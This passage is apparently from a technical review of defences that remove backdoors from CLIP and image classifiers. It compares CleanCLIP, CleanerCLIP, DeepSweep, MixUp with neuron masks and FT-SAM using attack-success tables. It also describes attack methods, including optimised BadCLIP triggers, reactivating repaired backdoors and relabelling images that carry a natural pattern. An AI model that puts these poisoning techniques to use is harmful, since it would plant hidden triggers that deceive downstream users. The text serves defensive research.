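The first triggers that CleanCLIP faced were mostly random noise. Singh, Croce and Hein (2024), in *Perturb and Recover*, replaced the noise with simple shapes. They poisoned OpenAI's published CLIP model by fine-tuning it on 400,000 pairs, 2,000 of them poisoned, and then ran CleanCLIP on 250,000 clean pairs. These are the attack success rates for the version with a ResNet-50 image encoder:

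| Trigger | Before repair | After CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Patch of random noise | 99.2% | 14.5% |
| Patch of coloured stripes | 99.8% | 62.3% |
| Overlay of random noise | 99.4% | 19.5% |
| Overlay of coloured stripes | 95.6% | 61.8% |
| Overlay of faint triangles | 85.7% | 48.7% |
| The word "Watermarked" in red | 95.6% | 42.4% |

The attacker needs no access to the model for any of these triggers. With a vision transformer as the image encoder instead, CleanCLIP reduced the attack success rate of the striped overlay to 15.2% but left that of the triangles at 91.4%, so it isn't easy to predict which shape will remain effective.

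Singh and colleagues then raised the weight of the matching loss up to 1,000 for the striped patch. Clean accuracy dropped, but the attack success rate stayed roughly constant. A weight of 1,000 is almost the same as using the matching loss alone, and when Bansal and colleagues did that with other triggers, the attack success rate was below 1%.

With the matching loss at its normal weight, raising the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.00003 lowered the same backdoor's attack success from 89.1% to 16.8% and clean accuracy from 55.5% to 49.8%. Singh and colleagues conclude that CleanCLIP works by moving the weights away from the poisoned model, and that its loss does not contribute to the defence.

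The two findings are more compatible than they may seem, because CleanCLIP uses AdamW, an optimiser that rescales its gradients. Multiplying a loss by 1,000 therefore barely lengthens the steps and mainly changes their direction, whereas a higher learning rate lengthens them. For the striped patch, how far the weights moved apparently mattered more than the direction.

But their conclusion is too strong as a general claim about the loss. Bansal and colleagues compared fine-tuning with and without the consistency loss, and the BadNets attack success rate was 10.46% with it and 99.8% without it. The runs at higher learning rates all used the loss, so they don't show what raising the learning rate would have achieved by itself.

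Another of their experiments says more about consistency than either of these. Singh and colleagues added stripes to CleanCLIP's augmentations and changed nothing else:

| Trigger | Usual augmentations | With stripes added |
|---|---|---|
| Striped overlay | 61.8% | 0.1% |
| "Watermarked" | 42.4% | 34.6% |

Clean accuracy stayed at about 53% throughout. The gradient argument for clean fine-tuning images predicts this, since the added stripes resemble only one of the two triggers. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can choose the right augmentation only by luck.

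Singh and colleagues' own repair drops the matching loss. It rewards the model for moving its features away from those of the poisoned model, while the caption loss preserves accuracy. At about the same clean accuracy as CleanCLIP, it reduced the attack success rate to 0.1% for the striped overlay, but only to 42.4% for the striped patch.

### BadCLIP and the reply in CleanerCLIP

BadCLIP is an attack on CLIP that optimises the trigger instead of using a fixed pattern, which requires access to the model. According to *CleanerCLIP*, older attacks create a new cluster of triggered images, whereas BadCLIP places them among the real features of the target class. This overlap resembles the entangled features that Min and colleagues saw at low poisoning rates.

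*CleanerCLIP* also adds a second comparison with and without the matching loss, on six attacks. Its starting point was OpenAI's CLIP, poisoned through a short fine-tuning run, and each repair used 500,000 clean pairs. These are the attack success rates:

| Attack | No repair | Plain fine-tuning | CleanCLIP | CleanerCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.28% | 62.14% | 1.88% | 0.45% |
| Blended | 68.70% | 40.45% | 13.29% | 12.84% |
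| SIG | 80.08% | 7.71% | 10.06% | 1.41% |
| WaNet | 91.83% | 0.57% | 0.53% | 0.15% |
| SSBA | 50.08% | 3.82% | 3.87% | 1.06% |
| BadCLIP | 99.27% | 96.22% | 69.87% | 17.85% |

The matching loss clearly helped against BadNets, Blended and BadCLIP, but plain fine-tuning protected nearly as well without it against SIG, WaNet and SSBA. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, however, plain fine-tuning left WaNet at 98%. Their CLIP had trained on poisoned data from the beginning, which probably established the backdoor more firmly, and they fine-tuned on a fifth as many pairs. The benefit of a consistency loss therefore depends on how well fine-tuning works without it.

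BadCLIP's attack success rate after CleanCLIP varies just as widely. *BadCLIP* reports 89.6%, according to Singh and colleagues, who reduced it to 40.1% with other training settings at nearly the same clean accuracy. *CleanerCLIP* reports 69.87%.

The addition in *CleanerCLIP* changes only the captions. In each pass it picks 1,000 captions, or 3,000 against BadCLIP, and writes two short versions of each. For "a brown dog chases a red ball", one version might be "dog chases ball" and the other "dog chases lamp". A further loss pulls the image towards the correct version and away from the altered one, which is meant to break the link between the trigger and the target text. The addition lowered BadCLIP's success rate from 69.87% to 17.85%, while clean accuracy fell from 52.61% to 51.29%.

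An ordinary classifier has no captions to rewrite. The nearest equivalent would be to change its class weight vectors, which serve the same purpose as CLIP's caption vectors. Feature Shift Tuning already does this without a consistency loss.

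## Other fine-tuning repairs and whether the backdoor stays removed

A defender can fine-tune without a matching loss on augmented images that keep their original labels. Two defences for ordinary image classifiers do this, using much stronger augmentations than PAD-FT, which flips images and changes their brightness or contrast.

### DeepSweep's search through 71 augmentations

*DeepSweep* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) applied 71 image transformations to test images for three backdoored networks. It discarded any transformation that pushed clean accuracy below 70% and kept the six with the lowest average attack success rate. One combines small shifts, rotations and changes of scale, another shrinks the image and pads it at random, and a third adds lens distortion. The other three are median filters, which smooth away small details by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood.

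The defender applies all six to 10,000 clean images, fine-tunes on the results for five passes, and later applies three of the six to every test image. Qiu and colleagues also ran the two halves separately. Each cell gives clean accuracy first and attack success rate second:

| Trigger | No repair | Augmented fine-tuning only | Test images transformed only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint optimised pattern, CIFAR-10 | 90.0% / 98.5% | 78.5% / 39.0% | 61.0% / 42.0% | 81.0% / 18.0% |
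| Optimised corner pattern, CIFAR-10 | 89.5% / 99.0% | 80.0% / 11.0% | 64.5% / 13.5% | 82.5% / 8.0% |
| Watermark, PubFig (celebrity faces) | 96.0% / 100% | 90.0% / 0.0% | 40.0% / 36.0% | 91.0% / 1.0% |

Augmented fine-tuning alone clearly weakened all three backdoors. But against a square patch on the same faces, the attack success rate could still reach 100% unless the defender also transformed the test images.

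These runs don't show how much the augmentation contributed, because Qiu and colleagues did not fine-tune for five passes on the same images without it. In their nearest comparison, they pruned the network and then fine-tuned it for one ordinary pass, which left attack success between 81% and 100% on these three triggers. Five passes might have reduced it further even with unchanged images. The defender also has an unusually large amount of clean data, given that PubFig's whole training set contains only 11,070 images. With 200 triggered images per test, a figure such as 39% is uncertain by about seven percentage points either way.

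The full defence reduced average attack success from 95.4% to 5.3% and clean accuracy from 90.7% to 83.1% across all eight attacks, five of which were not used in the search.

Flips and changes of brightness and contrast were among the 71 transformations, but none made the final six. Excluding the flip seems inconsistent with the search rule. In results Qiu and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper, flipping test images gives an average attack success of 77.5% across the three attacks used in the search, with clean accuracy around 90%. Two of the transformations they kept did worse, with attack success of 78.3% and 89.2%.

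Flipping reduced attack success to 9% or less for all four square patches tested, but attack success was still 88% for a watermark on CIFAR-10 and more than 96% for the two optimised patterns. On German traffic signs, flipping also cut clean accuracy from 96.0% to 53.5%, presumably because a mirrored "turn left" sign looks like "turn right". A consistency loss based on flips would train a network to give both signs the same label, so a defender has to check that an augmentation suits the classes before using it.

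### MixUp with neuron masks

Karim and colleagues use a single augmentation, MixUp, which blends two images and their labels:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

With $\lambda = 0.7$, a cat blended with a ship gets the label "70% cat, 30% ship". The Neural mask Fine-Tuning defence doesn't train the weights directly. It gives each neuron a mask, a number that multiplies all the weights feeding into that neuron. Every mask starts at 1 and can fall only to a lower limit, which is smaller in later layers. Fine-tuning can therefore weaken neurons, mostly in later layers, but it can't change the relative sizes of the weights feeding into a neuron.

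Karim and colleagues also offer a proof that MixUp removes backdoors. The ideal repair would train on images that carry the trigger and have their true labels. For a simplified two-class network and a small enough trigger, the proof says that the MixUp loss is at least as large as the loss of this ideal repair, so making the first small makes the second small too. One step bounds the network's response to the trigger $\delta$:

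$$f(\delta) \le \|\nabla f(\delta)\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2 \le \|\nabla f(x)\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2$$

The second inequality assumes that the network is no more sensitive to the trigger than to an ordinary image $x$. Karim and colleagues justify this by saying that such a network is the goal of an ideal repair. But a backdoored network is very sensitive to a small trigger, so the assumption probably fails where the proof is needed, and the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

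They replaced MixUp with other augmentations on CIFAR-10 at 10% poisoning and kept the masks. Cells again give clean accuracy and attack success rate:

| Augmentation | BadNets | SIG | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixUp | 90.82% / 1.74% | 87.16% / 0.12% | 93.17% / 0.31% |
| Cutout (blanks out a square) | 87.46% / 5.33% | 85.44% / 5.34% | 92.68% / 100% |
| CutMix (pastes in part of another image) | 86.95% / 7.42% | 86.16% / 6.31% | 92.55% / 99.58% |
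| AugMix (averages several distorted copies) | 87.85% / 6.13% | 86.56% / 5.17% | 92.66% / 100% |
| RandAugment (random strong distortions) | 61.96% / 35.35% | 82.36% / 4.83% | 80.72% / 58.48% |

Three augmentations that worked against the patch and the stripes had no effect on the Blended backdoor, while MixUp removed it almost completely. This is probably because MixUp combines images in the same way as the attack. The attack overlaid random noise $k$ on a photograph $x$ at 20% opacity, giving $0.2k + 0.8x$. MixUp with $\lambda = 0.8$ overlays a second photograph on the first at the same opacity and keeps 80% of the first one's label, so the network learns that a faint overlay should only slightly affect its prediction. Singh and colleagues' test with added stripes fits this explanation.

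The original design of AugMix includes a consistency loss, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between predictions on an image and two distorted copies. Karim and colleagues used the published code but do not mention whether they kept that loss. If they did, this row tests a consistency-based repair on an ordinary classifier, and the repair failed completely against Blended.

The masks matter as well as the augmentation. In the same experiments, ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, without MixUp or other special augmentation, reduced the Blended attack's success rate to 4.81%. The backdoor survived when masks were combined with Cutout, CutMix or AugMix.

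How much MixUp itself helps also varies with the attack. Karim and colleagues tested the masks with and without augmentation against WaNet and two attacks with learned triggers, using only 10 or 100 clean images. Without augmentation, attack success was only about 6 points higher, and clean accuracy was slightly better. They also added strong augmentation to two other defences. Against WaNet, it cut the attack success rate under a pruning defence from 8.10% to 4.12%, but also lowered clean accuracy by six points. Under FT-SAM, a fine-tuning defence, the attack success rate was 2.96% with or without the augmentation.

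### Repairs that change how the weights move

FT-SAM, a 2023 defence by Mingli Zhu and colleagues, changes the optimiser and keeps the supervised loss. Sharpness-aware minimisation, on which it builds, computes the gradient twice at each step. In its basic form, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla \mathcal{L}\!\left(\theta + \rho\, \frac{\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta)}{\|\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta)\|}\right)$$

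where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\rho$ is a small distance. The optimiser first takes a trial step in the direction that raises the loss fastest, measures the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. The gradient at this nearby worse point is usually larger than at the starting weights, so the weights move further than in ordinary fine-tuning.

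Sha and colleagues (2022) move the weights further by a simpler method, raising the learning rate. The large steps take the weights away from the backdoored solution, and a lower rate afterwards restores accuracy on clean images. Large steps can also damage ordinary behaviour, as they did when Singh and colleagues tripled CleanCLIP's learning rate.

Distance-driven detoxification, which Shaokui Wei and colleagues presented in 2025, searches for weights as far as possible from the starting ones while keeping the loss on clean images below a set limit. Feature Shift Tuning does something similar with the last layer alone. Karim and colleagues do the opposite and penalise masks for moving away from 1, because staying close to the original network protects clean accuracy. With very few clean images, removing this penalty lowers clean accuracy by about seven points.

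Karim and colleagues compared their method with FT-SAM, but not with Sha and colleagues' high learning rate, distance-driven detoxification or Feature Shift Tuning. These are their results on CIFAR-10 at 10% poisoning:

| Attack | No repair | Ordinary fine-tuning | FT-SAM | MixUp with masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 92.96% / 100% | 87.65% / 6.87% | 86.17% / 4.34% | 90.82% / 1.74% |
| Blended | 94.11% / 100% | 89.12% / 4.81% | 88.93% / 2.13% | 93.17% / 0.31% |
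| WaNet | 92.29% / 98.64% | 89.14% / 8.73% | 88.45% / 2.96% | 89.65% / 2.38% |

Most of the improvement comes from ordinary fine-tuning with 500 clean images, and the more elaborate methods remove a further two to six points. The masks have a clearer advantage in clean accuracy and in speed, taking 28 seconds on average against 99 for FT-SAM. As is usual in such comparisons, the team that developed one method also chose the settings for the others.

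A poisoning rate of 10% is also an easy test for fine-tuning, which Min and colleagues found mostly fails at 1%. But Karim and colleagues' additional tests used higher rates, up to 50%, where BadNets still succeeded 17.2% of the time after mask fine-tuning and 29.8% after FT-SAM. PAD-FT's results shouldn't be compared directly with these, because its defender has no trusted images and the caps remove much of the backdoor before fine-tuning begins.

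### A low attack success rate with many wrong answers

If the trigger makes a repaired network classify a cat as a frog when the target is "aeroplane", the attack success rate doesn't count the mistake. Karim and colleagues therefore also measured how many triggered images the repaired network assigned to their true class.

After mask fine-tuning, the model correctly classified 86.82% of images carrying the BadNets trigger, four points below its clean accuracy. For SIG, it correctly classified only 55.18%, although the attack success rate was 0.12% and clean accuracy was 87.16%. FT-SAM gave similar results for SIG, with 0.90% attack success and 57.64% of triggered images classified correctly. After either repair, SIG's stripes rarely sent images to the target class, but they still caused many other errors.

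Some of those errors may have nothing to do with the backdoor, because stripes across a 32-pixel image make the object harder to recognise. A network that never had a backdoor might make many of the same mistakes, and repeating the measurement on a clean network would show whether it does.

### Backdoors that come back

A repaired network can pass the usual tests and still keep most of what it needs to run the backdoor. In their 2024 paper on superficial safety, Min and colleagues trained repaired networks a little further on data that included the trigger and found that the backdoor could return. Any network will learn a backdoor from enough poisoned images, so the relevant measure is how much more easily a repaired network learns it than one that never had it.

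They also found that an attacker could reactivate the backdoor by sending queries to the repaired network, without changing its weights. Mingli Zhu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in the same year, using modified triggers that worked on networks where the original trigger no longer did. In both cases, the original trigger's low success rate was a poor measure of safety.

Min and colleagues explain the return of the backdoor by the short distance that most repairs travel. If $\theta_b$ stands for the backdoored weights and $\theta_r$ for the repaired ones, the networks between them have weights

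$$\theta_t = (1-t)\,\theta_r + t\,\theta_b, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

If the loss stays low all along this line, a little training can return the repaired network to the backdoored one. Min and colleagues conclude that repaired networks had not moved far enough from the backdoored ones along such paths. Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization, pushes the repaired network further away by making additional updates at points on the line between the two.

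Distance-driven detoxification rewards the movement away from the backdoored network that Min and colleagues recommend. Mask fine-tuning is designed to stay near that network. Its attack success rates are low, but they don't show how easily the backdoor would return, and Karim and colleagues did not retrain their repaired networks to test this.

No one appears to have published a test of whether a backdoor can be recovered after a consistency-based repair. Xu and colleagues did not retrain the networks they repaired with PAD-FT or try modified triggers on them, and the CleanCLIP results were measured straight after the repair.

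If Min and colleagues' explanation is right, PAD-FT should be vulnerable. On CIFAR-10 it fine-tunes only the 5,120 weights of the last layer, out of about 11 million in the network, and leaves every feature the backdoor used in place. The caps might make the backdoor harder to recover, since they limit how strongly those features can respond. But anyone who later removes the caps or trains the network further could accidentally undo much of the repair.

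### Backdoors that clean images carry

All these repairs rely on clean images not containing the trigger. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack whose trigger is already present in some clean images. The attacker finds such a pattern and changes only the labels of the images that contain it. At test time, she applies the same pattern to any image she chooses.

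The attack targets knowledge distillation, in which a new network, the student, learns to match an existing network's outputs on clean images. Distillation is a matching loss between two networks instead of two copies of an image. It normally removes a backdoor, because the student starts without one and never sees the trigger. Lee and colleagues trained backdoored ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, then distilled them into smaller students. Separately, they applied ordinary fine-tuning to the original networks with 1% of the data. These are the attack success rates:

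| Backdoor | Original network | Student after clean distillation | Original network after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.11% | 0.11% | 0.7% |
| Blended | 99.89% | 0.10% | 99.9% |
| WaNet | 99.98% | 0.09% | 0.0% |
| Natural pattern in one corner | 99.95% | 96.23% | 35.2% |
| Natural pattern across the image | 100% | 96.65% | 99.8% |

Distillation removed the three familiar backdoors almost entirely but passed both natural patterns on to the student. The internal measurements fit this result. In the BadNets network, the channels most responsible for the backdoor ranked around the 20th percentile of all channels by contribution on clean images, while those most responsible for the natural corner pattern ranked around the 79th.

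The fine-tuning results are harder to explain. Clean images activate these backdoors, so fine-tuning on correctly labelled clean images should weaken them, yet the backdoor that uses an image-wide pattern survived in ResNet-50. In ResNet-18, fine-tuning reduced the same attack's success rate to 3.0%, but clean accuracy fell from 68.2% to 54.7%. Perhaps the attacker's pattern is more exact than the natural ones, so training on the weaker natural examples doesn't always remove the backdoor.

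Pruning unusually sensitive channels reduced the corner pattern's success rate to 0.0% in both networks but hardly affected the image-wide pattern. For the corner pattern in ResNet-50, pruning supposedly raised clean accuracy to 78.4%, above the 76.74% of an unattacked network, so Lee and colleagues may have measured the two accuracies differently.

Strong augmentation did not stop the transfer. A small vision transformer student trained with MixUp, CutMix and RandAugment still learned both backdoors, with attack success rates of 88.42% for the corner pattern and 96.19% for the image-wide one. Blurring or heavily compressing the test images left the success rates of both attacks above 99% on the original network.

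Lee and colleagues give no results for a defence that uses a consistency loss between an image and its augmented copy. PAD-FT uses such a loss, but it would probably have trouble at the earlier step of selecting clean images. The relabelled images have ordinary pixels, and the backdoored network predicts their false labels, so their supervised loss is low and the defender could easily select them as clean.
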